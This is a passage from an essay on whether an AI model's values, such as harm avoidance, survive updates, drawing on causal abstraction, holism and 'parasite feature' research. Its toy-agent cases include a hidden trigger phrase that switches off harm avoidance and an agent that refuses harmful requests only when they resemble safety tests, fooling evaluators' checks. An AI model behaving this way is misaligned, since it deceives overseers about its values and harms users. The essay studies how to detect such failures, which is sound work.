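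The researchers tested only two algorithms, so most of the 159 matches differ in where they place an algorithm in the network, not in which algorithm they use. In further experiments with a wider range of algorithms and logical tasks, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 3,700 in networks with five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match. These matches did not rely on learned rotations, so they can't be explained by alignment maps powerful enough to make nearly anything fit.

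The networks were tiny, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether large language models have the same problem. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why it would. Models with many abilities may have less ambiguity, since the number of matches fell as a network learned more tasks at once, up to four, with no clear further decline beyond that.

They also discuss the pragmatic reply that perhaps nobody needs a unique explanation if several all predict a network's behaviour and help people to control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This reply works for an unchanged network but is weaker for an updated one, because explanations that make the same predictions about the original network can make different predictions about its successor.

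The toy agent's threshold is 1 for harmless actions and 3 for harmful ones. One evaluator says that harm adds 2 to the threshold, and another says that harm triples it. Swapping harm or benefit can't distinguish these descriptions, because the threshold for harmless actions is always 1. An update then makes the agent more reluctant in general, raising the thresholds to 2 and 4. Harm still adds 2, so its weight is unchanged under the first description, but it now only doubles the threshold, so its weight has fallen under the second.

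Looking inside the network might show whether it adds or multiplies, but an evaluator might also find a perfect match for each. A claim that a value has persisted is therefore incomplete without the description under which it persisted. If several models fit the original network, an evaluator can test each on the updated network and report which still fit.

### Can the purpose settle the grain?

Perhaps the right description depends on why someone is making the comparison. A warehouse might use the toy agent to move pallets, and a bank might use it to move money. After update B, the warehouse can keep its agent but the bank can't, and the bank needs a description that separates financial harm from physical harm.

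Kinney and Watson defend a general version of this idea. They point out that causal feature learning merges two causes only if their effects are exactly equal. In their invented example, 2.6% of people who smoke Marlboros die before the age of 50, compared with 2.4% of those who smoke other brands, so the method treats the brands as different causes. It also merges dying before 50 with dying after 90, because smoking changes the probability of both in the same way. Exact equality would be a poor rule for a chatbot too, because its refusal rates for two kinds of harm will hardly ever be identical. An evaluator has to decide how large a difference matters.

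Their alternative adds the preferences of whoever will act on the information. It merges two causes if both are best choices for that person, or if neither is. With the preferences in their example, the expected payoff is about 1,947 for not smoking, 1,772 for Marlboros and 1,729 for other brands. Neither Marlboros nor other brands are the best choice, so the method merges them. It keeps early and late death separate because people care about the difference.

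The second result is useful because a persistence test must also choose how finely to describe the effect. Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, argue that proportionality doesn't yet settle that choice. For example, a chatbot can refuse outright, give a warning and then help, or give a deliberately useless answer. Facts about causes alone don't seem to determine whether "refuse" should cover all three, but someone who relies on the chatbot will often have a clear view.

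In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo argue similarly that people's goals should decide how much detail to drop. Woodward partly disagrees, replying that temperature and pressure, for example, can replace a full description of a gas's molecules with almost no loss of relevant information, whatever anybody's goals are. Where dropping detail does lose information, he agrees that people weigh the loss against other aims, but he doubts that there is one correct way to weigh them. If there isn't, a person's purpose determines how much detail to keep only when their preferences are already known and precise.

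Letting the purpose decide the level of detail creates another problem for values. The warehouse would say that harm avoidance persisted and the bank would say that it didn't, although they agree on every fact about the agent. Even if they are asking different questions, a developer with millions of users has no single purpose, and if it can choose the description after seeing the results, it can nearly always find one under which the value survived.

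Kinney and Watson's rule can also merge too much. It only distinguishes the best options from the rest. If an evaluator's only decision is whether to release an update, a slightly careless agent and a malicious one may fall into the same group, "do not release". That grouping is enough to make the decision, but it doesn't help the evaluator work out what went wrong.

Purpose is therefore better used to choose among accurate descriptions than to replace accuracy. The warehouse may leave out financial harm, but if its description uses a single variable for all harm, it will mispredict the agent's behavior as soon as someone asks the agent to place an order. The developer also has to choose the description before the update. If the developer wrote down beforehand that harm includes financial loss, the score of 60% on financially harmful sources counts as a failure, even with an average of 90%.

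## Can one value be picked out if its role depends on the whole network?

So far we have assumed that an evaluator can describe harm avoidance separately from the rest of the network it belongs to. Holists in the philosophy of mind deny that beliefs and desires can be described separately, because each depends on all the others. If the same is true of values, an update to anything in the network changes every value in it, and describing the network in more or less detail won't help.

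### The holist argument

Applied to values, the argument runs as follows:

1. A value is the value it is because of its role in the system.
2. That role includes its connections with the system's beliefs, concepts and other values.
3. There is no principled way to count some of these connections and ignore others, so they all count.
4. Every update changes some of them.
5. Therefore no value survives any update.

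The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that a mental state's type depends on its role in a system and not on its internal constitution. The causal approach to values needs a similar doctrine, because it allows a value to survive a change in the weights. Block (1998) writes that a thought's role includes the effects it would have had in other circumstances, and interventions test claims about such effects.

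The problem begins with the second and third steps. In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, Block imagines that your pains make you say "darn" and mine make me say "damn". The difference can matter mentally, since a person may have a policy of saying one word and not the other. So if we define pain by its place in a theory of the whole mind, our pains differ. Our desires to avoid pain and the beliefs that interact with those desires then differ too, and so on until we share no mental states at all.

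Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, describe the same problem for beliefs and the meanings of words. If part of a belief's role in inference determines its content, it is hard to avoid concluding that the whole role does. In that case, one person at two different times never means the same thing by what they say. A network before and after an update is likewise one system at two different times.

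Fodor and Lepore find that conclusion outlandish and count it against theories that define meaning by role. One could avoid the same conclusion about values by rejecting the first step, but then it would be hard to say how the malicious agent differs from a kind one, since both recognise harm equally well.

### Does a network have separate beliefs?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) make a related argument about neural networks in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They start from the everyday assumption that beliefs and desires are separate states, each with its own content and effects. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may want both to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, but go to the office only because she wants to talk to her assistant. Her desire to send email would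 have taken her there if she hadn't had the other desire.

To show how a network might lack such states, Ramsey and colleagues trained one with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no part of the second network corresponded to the extra statement. Each statement was stored across many weights, each of which also helped to store other statements. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored statement rather than another caused a given answer.

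Ramsey and colleagues consider two ways of finding beliefs in the network anyway. The first identifies a belief with the pattern of activations that a statement produces. They reply that a belief lasts for years, while the pattern disappears with the next input. The second identifies a belief with the network's standing disposition to produce that pattern. Dispositions last, but Ramsey and colleagues call them "functionally inseparable" because the same weights underlie them all.

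If harm avoidance is a mechanism, the first reply doesn't affect it, since a mechanism remains in place between inputs. The second reply does affect it, because the weights that make harm count may also make everything else count. But Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out a hidden encoding in which the statements are separate, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought the critic should have to show that such an encoding was likely. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such encodings, and it found two separate price checks in Alpaca.

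They argued only that if networks of this kind are the right models of human memory, beliefs as we ordinarily conceive them don't exist. They took no position on whether the networks are the right models.

### What the high-level model leaves out

Causal abstraction offers a reply to the third step of the holist argument. A high-level model defines which connections matter, and the value can stay the same through any change the model leaves out. For example, if an update changes the toy agent's refusals from "I can't do that" to "I won't do that", both still count as "refrain" in the model.

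The facts that fix meanings may be so connected that changing one changes the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) points out that concluding that all the meanings change too requires a further assumption, that every difference in those facts makes a difference to meaning. An abstraction drops this assumption, because it merges many states of the network into one setting. The roles of two values can therefore be connected throughout the network without every change in one changing the description of the other.

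Block anticipates this move and asks which causes and effects are supposed to count. He reports that years of discussion have produced no functional definition even of pain. Still, he denies that the lack of a principled line means every cause and effect counts, just as the lack of one between bald and hairy men doesn't mean everyone is bald.

According to Block, David Lewis suggested that a state need only fit most of its role. If three connections define harm avoidance, a state with any two of them would count as harm avoidance. The value could then survive small changes, but it would also count as surviving if it lost the one connection somebody cares about. Another problem is that more than one state may fit most of the role.

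Other holists require concepts to be similar rather than the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty with this. Two people's concepts of a cat seem similar because they share beliefs such as "cats make good pets", yet a strict holist can't say that they share the concept of a pet. This is less of a problem when comparing two versions of a network, because the evaluator can fix both ends of the causal chain from outside by giving both versions the same requests and classifying their replies by the same rule. The variables in between aren't fixed in this way, which is why refitting could hide update A.

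The investigator has to answer Block's question about which connections count before applying causal abstraction, which then tests only whether the network fits that answer. A holist can object that the boundary around the value therefore comes from the investigator rather than the network. The strength of this objection depends on the update.

### A changed belief

Suppose an update teaches the toy agent that banks refund all stolen or lost money. The agent stops expecting any harm from actions that take someone's money, so it performs them for a benefit of 1. Its choices in all fifteen cases match those after update B, which made the agent ignore financial harm.

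The evaluator can tell the two updates apart using the variable k, which records the kind of harm the agent expects. A source request saying that the victim's bank has collapsed and nobody will be refunded sets k to "financial". The evaluator then copies that value into an ordinary request to take someone's money for a benefit of 2. After the update that gave the agent a new belief, the swap makes the agent refrain, as it would have before the update, because the new belief changed what sets k. After update B, the swap has no effect and the agent takes the money, because that update changed what happens once k is set.

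But suppose the agent learns instead that rich people hardly suffer when they lose money. One evaluator uses k to represent lost money, so k is unchanged, and in that model the agent has stopped counting some losses as harm. Another uses k to represent suffering, so the change comes before k, and in that model the agent has only acquired a new belief. If the network represents both the loss and the suffering, both models can pass every swap, and the holist can fairly say that the evaluators chose where to draw the line between belief and value. If the network represents only one of the two, the evaluators can draw the line in only one of these places.

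### A stronger rival

Now give the agent a second value, obedience. Let o be 1 if its user has ordered the action and 0 otherwise, and let the agent act if

g + r × o ≥ 1 + w × h

At first the weight of orders, r, is 1 and the weight of harm, w, is 2. One update raises r to 3, and another lowers w to 0 without changing r. The table gives the smallest benefit at which the agent acts.

| | Before | Orders count for more | Harm counts for nothing |
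|---|---|---|---|
| No order, harmless | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No order, harmful | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Order, harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order, harmful | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When there is an order, both updated agents will take any action. To tell them apart, the evaluator starts with a case where a harmful action is ordered and has a benefit of 2, then copies in o = 0 from a run without an order. The agent with the stronger rival refrains, and the agent that lost its concern for harm acts. The first agent resembles Alice, whose wish to send email had no effect that day but would have if her other desire had been absent.

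The holist can object that a value is a disposition to weigh one thing against others. Before the update, an order offset half the weight of harm, and after it, an order offsets one and a half times that weight. Someone who wanted an agent that wouldn't hurt people on command no longer has one. The claim that harm avoidance survived relies on measuring harm against benefit rather than against orders.

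Which value counts as changed can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose an update to the original agent triples the weights of benefit and orders and the fixed 1, but leaves w at 2. The new rule is the same as if w had fallen to two-thirds and nothing else had changed. Swapping h, g and o can't show whether harm now matters less or everything else matters more. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the ratios of the weights. In the table, the ratio of harm to benefit is the same after the first update, and the ratio of harm to orders has fallen to a third.

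### A rare exception

In the third case, an update adds a trigger, such as a certain phrase, that switches harm avoidance off. Some fine-tuned language models misbehave only in particular contexts in much this way. Without the rule about orders, the agent's threshold becomes

t = 1 + 2 × h × (1 − z)

where z is 1 if the phrase is present. The evaluator's causal model has no variable for z. Suppose the phrase occurs in one request in 1,000, and half of all actions are harmful. The old model is wrong when the base contains the phrase, the source is harmful, and the base has a benefit of 1 or 2. This happens in

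1/1,000 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 0.02%

of swaps, so a random sample of 1,000 has about an 82% chance of showing no error.

An evaluator who suspects that the phrase affects the agent's behavior can test this by copying z from one request into another. Copying z = 1 into a harmful request with a benefit of 2 makes the agent act. Copying z = 0 into a harmful request that contains the phrase restores the original threshold, which would be impossible if the update had removed harm avoidance altogether. The old mechanism is therefore still there, but few people would say that the value simply survived.

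An update that makes the agent behave differently when a request contains a trigger phrase is an awkward case for the reply to holism. If changes that the model leaves out never matter, the trigger doesn't matter, which is absurd. The reply has to be narrower. A model may leave something out only if its predictions stay correct however that thing varies, within a range of inputs declared in advance. If the range includes requests with the phrase, the old model does not correctly describe the updated agent.

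Someone still has to choose the range, and the holist can also object that a causal model's structure doesn't determine which exceptions belong to the value. Suppose another agent's threshold follows the same formula, but z is 1 when hurting an attacker is the only way to protect a victim. The two causal models have the same form, yet most people would regard this exception as part of a sensible concern about harm and the exception for the phrase as a defect in it.

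### When is a value separable?

In all three cases the investigator chose the boundary, but the network determined whether the interventions had the predicted effects. The reply to holism therefore needs the network to have a property that it might lack. Harm avoidance is separable if it is possible to change how harm affects the choice without changing how anything else does. In symbols, let j be an intervention on the network that is meant to change only the role of harm, and let H′ be the high-level model with only that mechanism rewritten. Then for every other variable Y,

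L_j(b; Z_Y ← Z_Y(s)) = H′(b; Y ← Y(s))

where L_j is the network under j and Z_Y is the part that matches Y. The requirement is an interventional version of Henry's forgetting about the car keys and nothing else.

Two networks can make the same choices even if a single value can be picked out in only one of them. Suppose both require a benefit of 3 for any action that is harmful, illegal or both, and a benefit of 1 otherwise. The first has one unit for harm and another for illegality. The second maps the words of a request directly to a single unit for "objectionable". Disconnecting the harm unit in the first network lowers the required benefit to 1 for harmful but legal actions and leaves it at 3 for illegal ones. Disconnecting the single unit in the second lowers it to 1 for all actions, including illegal ones.

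A swap also shows the difference between the two networks. The base is a legal, harmless action with a benefit of 2, and the source is an illegal but harmless one. Copying the appraisal of harm from the source to the base should change nothing, because neither action is harmful. The first network still acts, but the second refrains, because the only unit available to copy also carries the illegality. A high-level model with separate variables for harm and illegality is therefore false of the second network.

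That answer depends on how the alignment map is restricted. Geiger and colleagues require the interventions used to compare a network with its high-level model to be modular, so that performing one does not disturb the others. But they also show that any invertible map supplies a set of interventions with this property. Without limits on the map, separability would therefore be almost guaranteed. It is a substantial claim only if the evaluator restricts the map in advance, for instance to rotations, and the interventions then work on new inputs.

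Whether the values of real language models are separable is an open question. *The AI is the model*, an essay about an AI's representation of human values, argues that training a system end to end fits every part to every other part, so one shouldn't expect a separate component that holds the values. By contrast, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that modularity, a feature of human cognition, also emerges in language models. But that finding is about how cognition is organised, and a model could keep different abilities separate while still using one appraisal for everything it has learned to refuse.

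Developers may have some influence over whether one value can be picked out. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes modularity that designers build in, by joining separate components, from modularity that they encourage through the training data and objective. The paper is about separating linguistic skill from other abilities, but a developer could try either approach with values. If a network has only one unit for "objectionable", which combines harm and illegality, an evaluator can still test whether the combined aversion survived an update, but not whether harm avoidance alone did.

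## Can the test pass when the network does not use the value?

Every interchange intervention can turn out as the causal model of harm avoidance predicts even when harm plays no part in the network's choices. The network would then pass the test even though the value had disappeared in the update or had never existed. This can happen because the evaluator chooses the alignment map to make the swaps succeed, and a flexible enough map can make them succeed in almost any network. This problem is more serious than that of a network that combines harm and illegality in one unit, because that network still uses harm when it chooses.

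### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The proof that a network implements every algorithm for a task it solves, provided nothing limits the map, comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. An algorithm here is a high-level causal model that gives the right answers. The theorem concerns interchange interventions. For any network and any algorithm for the same task, it guarantees an invertible map under which every such swap gives the output that the algorithm predicts, on five assumptions:

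1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. All finite strings of text meet this condition.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each high-level variable a unit of its own and leave at least one spare in every layer.
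5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They prove, for example, that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second if its arithmetic is exact. The third can fail in theory for models with a large vocabulary, but it seems to hold in practice.

To see how the proof works, suppose the toy agent declines harmful requests only because they resemble safety tests, and that it makes the right choice in all ten combinations of benefit and harm. The evaluator re-expresses the agent's activations as two coordinates. The first is 1 if the action is harmful and 0 otherwise. The second is a number that identifies the combination.

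Now let the base be a harmless action with a benefit of 2, which the agent takes. Copying the first coordinate from a harmful source gives a mismatched pair, "harmful" together with the code number of a harmless action. No ordinary run produces that pair, so the evaluator can choose which activations it stands for, and picks some that make the agent refrain. Once the evaluator has matched every mismatched pair to activations that produce the action the causal model predicts, all swaps succeed. The agent's reasons had no influence on this result, because the evaluator wrote the predictions into the map. The agent only had to have some activations that lead to acting and others that lead to refraining.

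### Fitting networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity and tested them on new examples. The simplest maps matched variables to whole units. The next were rotations, as in the original version of distributed alignment search (DAS), and the most complex were small neural networks whose inputs can be recovered exactly from their outputs.

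They first repeated the same-or-different experiment on a three-layer network. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the two sameness checks fell substantially in the third layer. An evaluator might have concluded that the network makes the checks early and has merged them by the third layer. With the most complex maps, IIA no longer fell and was close to 100% in every layer. These maps also reached over 80% on a version of the network with random weights, where guessing gives about 50%.

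For the rival algorithm that stores only the first object's identity, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When the researchers cut the training set to 1,000 examples, the map scored over 99% on those examples. With 1.28 million examples, it never exceeded 55%, even on the training set. The map was probably too small to memorise so many cases, so a fit that the theorem guarantees can still be unattainable in practice.

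The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published versions from throughout training. In the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The high-level model records in one variable whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Only the larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned this task. Yet the complex maps achieved a near-perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned the high-level model, less accurately, with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which fail the task.

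The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map fitted the model almost perfectly at every step, even before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. A test should behave this way, but the linear maps' scores were sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the maps may also have supplied part of the answer.

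A network that fails a task should not be able to pass a complete test. If the base and the source are the same input, an intervention through an invertible map changes nothing, and the network gives its usual wrong answer. The random models could score near 100% because pairs of different inputs don't reveal this failure. An evaluator can reveal it by reporting ordinary accuracy alongside IIA.

### Why the test then adds nothing to behaviour

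The fifth assumption is that the network behaves as the high-level model predicts. If the other four assumptions also hold, such a network will pass the causal test under some map. If a network's behaviour differs from the prediction on any input, it will fail under every map, because it fails when that input is swapped with itself. With unrestricted maps, passing the test is therefore equivalent to matching the high-level model's behaviour.

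An unrestricted map removes the reason for preferring the causal test to a behavioural one. After update B, the blind agent and the indifferent one make the same choices, but swaps could distinguish them. With an unrestricted map, the causal model of either agent would fit the other perfectly, so the test could not tell them apart.

Sutter and colleagues found much the same in a network whose algorithm they knew. The task used six objects in three consecutive pairs, and the answer was yes if the objects in the middle pair matched each other and so did those in at least one outer pair. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers yes if either check succeeds. Another first checks whether either outer pair matches, then combines the result with the middle pair. They trained a network to use the first algorithm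 and store its variables in the second layer. In that layer, rotations gave the first algorithm an IIA of nearly 100% and the second about 75%, while complex maps gave both nearly 100%. If an update had replaced one algorithm with the other, an evaluator using complex maps would have seen no change.

Philosophers had already debated a version of this problem. In 1967 Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system carries out a computation if one can map its states to the computation's states so that the transitions correspond. Geiger and colleagues recount how "triviality" arguments convinced many philosophers that this condition was too weak. In the best-known version, Putnam argued that any ordinary object, even a rock, would then carry out every finite computation, because one can label its successive states however one likes. David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the system must also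 divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation.

Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise. A labelling of a rock's states has to fit only what actually happens to the rock, whereas an alignment map also has to fit the results of interventions. The theorem shows that trivial matches are still possible if the evaluator can choose the map freely. Geiger and colleagues point out that lax rules for the mapping also allow too many claims about what a system represents. An evaluator could find variables for harm, legality and the user's star sign in the same network.

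### Parasite features

That proof doesn't apply to linear maps, which are too rigid. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can also make a network appear to use a variable that it doesn't use.

In one thought experiment, a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, so "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are". Someone adds a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a linear map can combine this unit with the direction in activation space that controls the verb. Copying "gender" from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", as if the verb depended on the subject's gender.

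The result is a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates the inputs to a direction that steers the output, although the network doesn't connect the two in that task. The mechanism is easiest to see when the swap involves a single coordinate of an invertible linear map. The activations after the swap are

h* = h(b) + [r · (h(s) − h(b))] w

where h(b) and h(s) are the activations on the base and the source. The swap measures how much they differ along the reading direction r, then adds that amount to the base along the writing direction w. In a general linear map, r and w can point in different directions. In a rotation they are identical, so the swap must write along the direction it reads.

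A third update to the toy agent, update C, shows how this could produce a false report that a value persisted. Before the update, one unit, p, is 1 if the action is harmful and 0 otherwise, and a second unit, m, equals g − 0.5. The agent acts if m − 2p is above zero, which gives the usual thresholds of 1 and 3. Update C makes the agent respond to r, which is now 1 if the request resembles a safety test and 0 otherwise. After the update, m equals g − 0.5 − 2r, and the agent acts if m alone is above zero. The unit p still registers harm, but it no longer affects whether the agent acts.

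On the usual test requests, harm and resemblance to a safety test always occur together, so the agent's choices are unchanged. An evaluator who refits the alignment can use the coordinates p and m + 2p. Copying p from a harmful source into a harmless base, while keeping m + 2p fixed, raises p by 1 and lowers m by 2. The agent then needs a benefit of 3, as the old causal model predicts. IIA is 100%, so the evaluator concludes that harm avoidance has survived.

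A rotation can't do this when p is only 0 or 1, because it can't amplify such a small difference. If p were 0 or 20 instead, turning the axes by about 6 degrees would be enough, and IIA would again be 100%. Sutter and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for rotations. For linear maps in general, they require a direction that separates the inputs, a direction that steers the output, and activations that satisfy

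gap / spread > (reach + threshold) / (2 × separation)

Spread is the largest difference along the separating direction between two inputs of the same class, and separation is the minimum distance of each class from the midpoint. The other three terms are measured along the steering direction. Threshold is how far the activations must move from the midpoint to determine the output, reach is the furthest the activations lie from the midpoint in ordinary runs, and gap is the smallest distance between any of those activations and a threshold. The condition ensures that a map can amplify the difference between classes enough to change the output without amplifying differences within a class too much.

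### Gender, arithmetic and sentiment

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in pythia-1b, a language model with a billion parameters. They trained maps to make a masculine subject produce a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. Each map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, because it rotated all the activations and then applied a more general linear map to just two coordinates. On new sentence pairs, these maps strongly affected the verb in many layers, while rotations alone had a weaker effect.

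That difference did not appear in GPT-2 Medium, an older model, where rotations worked about as well as the richer maps. Each method shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs about twelvefold in its best layer. The researchers leave open whether the rotations had found parasites there, but the result is a reason not to assume that rotations are safe.

Nobody would propose that gender controls verb number, so this parasite is harmless. Their second case is more troubling because other researchers had proposed the variable, the carry, as a plausible part of how a model adds. When Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds 27 and 64, the units digits sum to more than 9, which requires carrying a one. Adding 18 and 11 requires no carry. Copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find the carry with rotations,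 but the swaps worked with the slightly richer maps.

Several further tests suggest that the map had found a subspace the model doesn't normally use. Removing this two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size gave 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The subspace therefore mattered very little, though perhaps slightly more than a random one. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop doesn't prove that the model never used the subspace.

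The researchers also retrained the map so that the carry would change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. No sensible method of addition does this, but the swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time for every number. This strengthens the case, because the carry signal could apparently be attached to almost any change in the answer. Llama may still represent the carry somewhere, possibly in a non-linear form.

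In another experiment, the researchers made a review's topic, food or entertainment, control whether Llama called the review positive or negative, which normally depends on the adjectives. Swapping the topic still made the target answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other answer when the nouns and adjectives were absent from the map's training set, so parasites can carry over to new words.

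### Is every detour an illusion?

In 2024, Makelov and colleagues had described a narrower problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, an "interpretability illusion" that also combines two directions. The first distinguishes the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it doesn't distinguish the inputs in ordinary runs but would affect the output if activated. A swap along a direction between the two can carry information from the first into the second and change the output.

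Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that a swap isn't misleading just because it uses a disconnected direction, meaning one with no effect on the output. Suppose a network stores harm in two units and its later layers read only the first. A rotation that finds harm in both units will write partly to the second. The swap still correctly describes how the network works, because the first unit carries harm in ordinary runs too.

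Sutter and colleagues treat Makelov's illusions as a special case of parasites. In a parasite, the separating direction may have a real use in some other task, and the steering direction may be active in ordinary runs. They object to the connection between the two, which exists only in the map. This avoids Wu's reply, but it requires a way to tell whether a network connects two directions. Sutter and colleagues suggest two kinds of evidence for independence. The properties may be unrelated in the data, as gender and verb number are in English, or moving along the separating direction may leave the steering threshold unchanged. They think either is usually sufficient, but neither is necessary.

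A related approach is to check whether a swap creates activations that ordinary inputs never produce. Grant and colleagues (2025) distinguish harmless departures, which are confined to directions that don't affect the output, from pernicious ones, which activate unusual pathways. This check would help with the dormant directions in Makelov's illusion, but it would miss update C. If the evaluator copies harm into a harmless action with a benefit of 2, the two units become 1 and −0.5, exactly the activations that an ordinary harmful request with the same benefit produces.

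### How flexible should the map be?

One response is to allow only rotations, or only linear maps. In the experiments with Pythia, linear maps fitted the model better as it learned the task, whereas complex maps fitted it from the start. But limiting the map means assuming that networks store concepts as directions, and Sutter and colleagues (2025) cite work suggesting that language models represent numbers in curved structures. The test can miss a variable that the network uses if the limit is strict, or find one that it doesn't use if the limit is loose. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance these errors.

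An evaluator comparing a network before and after an update should at least fix the type of map in advance. Suppose the evaluator can find harm with a rotation before the update, but only with a richer map afterward. The network may now encode harm in a more complicated way, or it may have stopped using the value, and the richer map may be flexible enough to pass the test anyway. The first explanation is plausible. In the task with six objects, rotations fitted one algorithm in the last two layers increasingly well early in training and then less well, while complex maps kept fitting it almost perfectly. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network started with a simple code and later replaced it with a non-linear one.

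Researchers debated a similar problem with probes, where a complex probe might memorise the answers instead of finding them in the activations. They did not agree on a solution, but some of their suggestions apply to alignment maps. For example, an evaluator can report accuracy at several levels of map complexity instead of choosing one. If the simplest map that finds harm is a rotation before the update and an eight-layer network afterward, the evaluator should explain that change even if both maps score 100%.

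### Which new inputs count?

Sutter and colleagues' 2025 experiments give some support to Geiger and colleagues' requirement that a description also hold for new inputs. In the main experiment with Pythia, the training and test sentences differed but could contain the same names. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised model, so their earlier success on that model seems to have depended on familiar names. On the trained model, complex maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well.

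Testing on new inputs of the same general kind is not always enough to rule out a false pass. The random network in the same-or-different task scored over 80% on examples that were not used to fit its map, and the link between topic and sentiment held even when the vocabulary changed completely. For a value, the most useful new inputs separate the consideration from whatever the network might be using instead.

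After update C, rewording the usual requests would reveal nothing if the new versions still resembled safety tests. But if half of the base requests are harmful and none of them resembles a safety test, IIA with the refitted map falls from 100% to 85%. The agent also starts to do harm for a benefit of 1, so an ordinary behavioural test on the same requests would find the problem too. Such requests are hard to think of, because an evaluator usually doesn't know which shortcut an update might have taught the network.

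### Checks for a before-and-after comparison

The following table compares several checks on the toy agent, assuming as before that half of all actions are harmful and the five levels of benefit are equally common.

| Check | Before | After update C |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on the usual requests | All correct | All correct |
| Swaps with a refitted linear map | 100% | 100% |
| Swaps with the original alignment | 100% | 80% |
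| Swaps with a refitted linear map on requests unlike safety tests | 100% | 85% |
| Setting the harm unit p to 0 | Threshold for harm falls from 3 to 1 | No change |

The original alignment detects update C because copying p alone no longer affects the choice, so the score is 80%, as for any swap with no effect. But this check is unreliable if the original match was already a parasite. Its two unrelated directions might survive the update, making it look as if a real value had persisted. Or the update might move one of them, which would look like the loss of a value the network never had. The evaluator therefore needs to rule out parasites before the update as well as after it.

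Removing a direction tests whether the network depends on it, and removing random directions shows how much damage to expect from any removal. If removing the harm direction mattered before an update but made no difference afterward, a high IIA would no longer be good evidence that the value persisted. In the toy agent, the evaluator has to remove p while leaving m unchanged, because the agent needs m to weigh benefits. Removing both would disrupt the agent's choices even after update C.

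Sutter and colleagues also used a more detailed check, an intervention landscape. They moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space a map had found and recorded how the output changed. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the gender and carry parasites, the inputs lay in a region where the output stayed the same. The two classes separated along one diagonal, and the output changed along the other.

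Such a landscape can show whether an update has disconnected an appraisal from the choice, but only in suitable coordinates. In the toy agent's refitted coordinates, the landscapes before and after update C are identical. If the evaluator plots p against m instead, the boundary between acting and refraining slopes before the update, because harm raises the benefit required to act, and is flat afterwards.

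Running the same search on a network with random weights tests whether the search could have produced the high score without training. For a value, a tougher comparison would be a language model that has learned to recognise harm but not to avoid it, because it would have the separating direction that a parasite needs, which a random network may lack. Evaluators can also try to fit an absurd causal model, as in the experiment that made a carry change the answer by 7. If a map can make harm control the language of a chatbot's reply as easily as it makes harm control refusal, the refusal result is little evidence about the chatbot's values.

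Parasites that work through a general reluctance to act require a different check, modeled on what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. The evaluator would test whether harm and illegality can each be changed without affecting the other. Suppose an action is both harmful and illegal and has a benefit of 2, and the agent requires a benefit of 3 if either applies. Copying "harmless" into this case should change nothing, because the action is still illegal. Copying "legal" should also change nothing, because the action is still harmful. A parasite that reads harm and lowers a general reluctance would instead make the agent act when "harmless" is copied in. Passing both tests would count against such a shared pathway, which a test on legal actions alone could miss.

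A developer can also check the whole procedure on a copy of the network that it has trained to lose the value but behave the same on the usual requests. If the altered copy scores as high as the original, the same score after a real update is no evidence that the value survived. Sutter and colleagues did something similar when they trained networks to use a known algorithm and found that they couldn't identify it using complex maps.

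## What has been found when fine-tuned models are compared with their originals?

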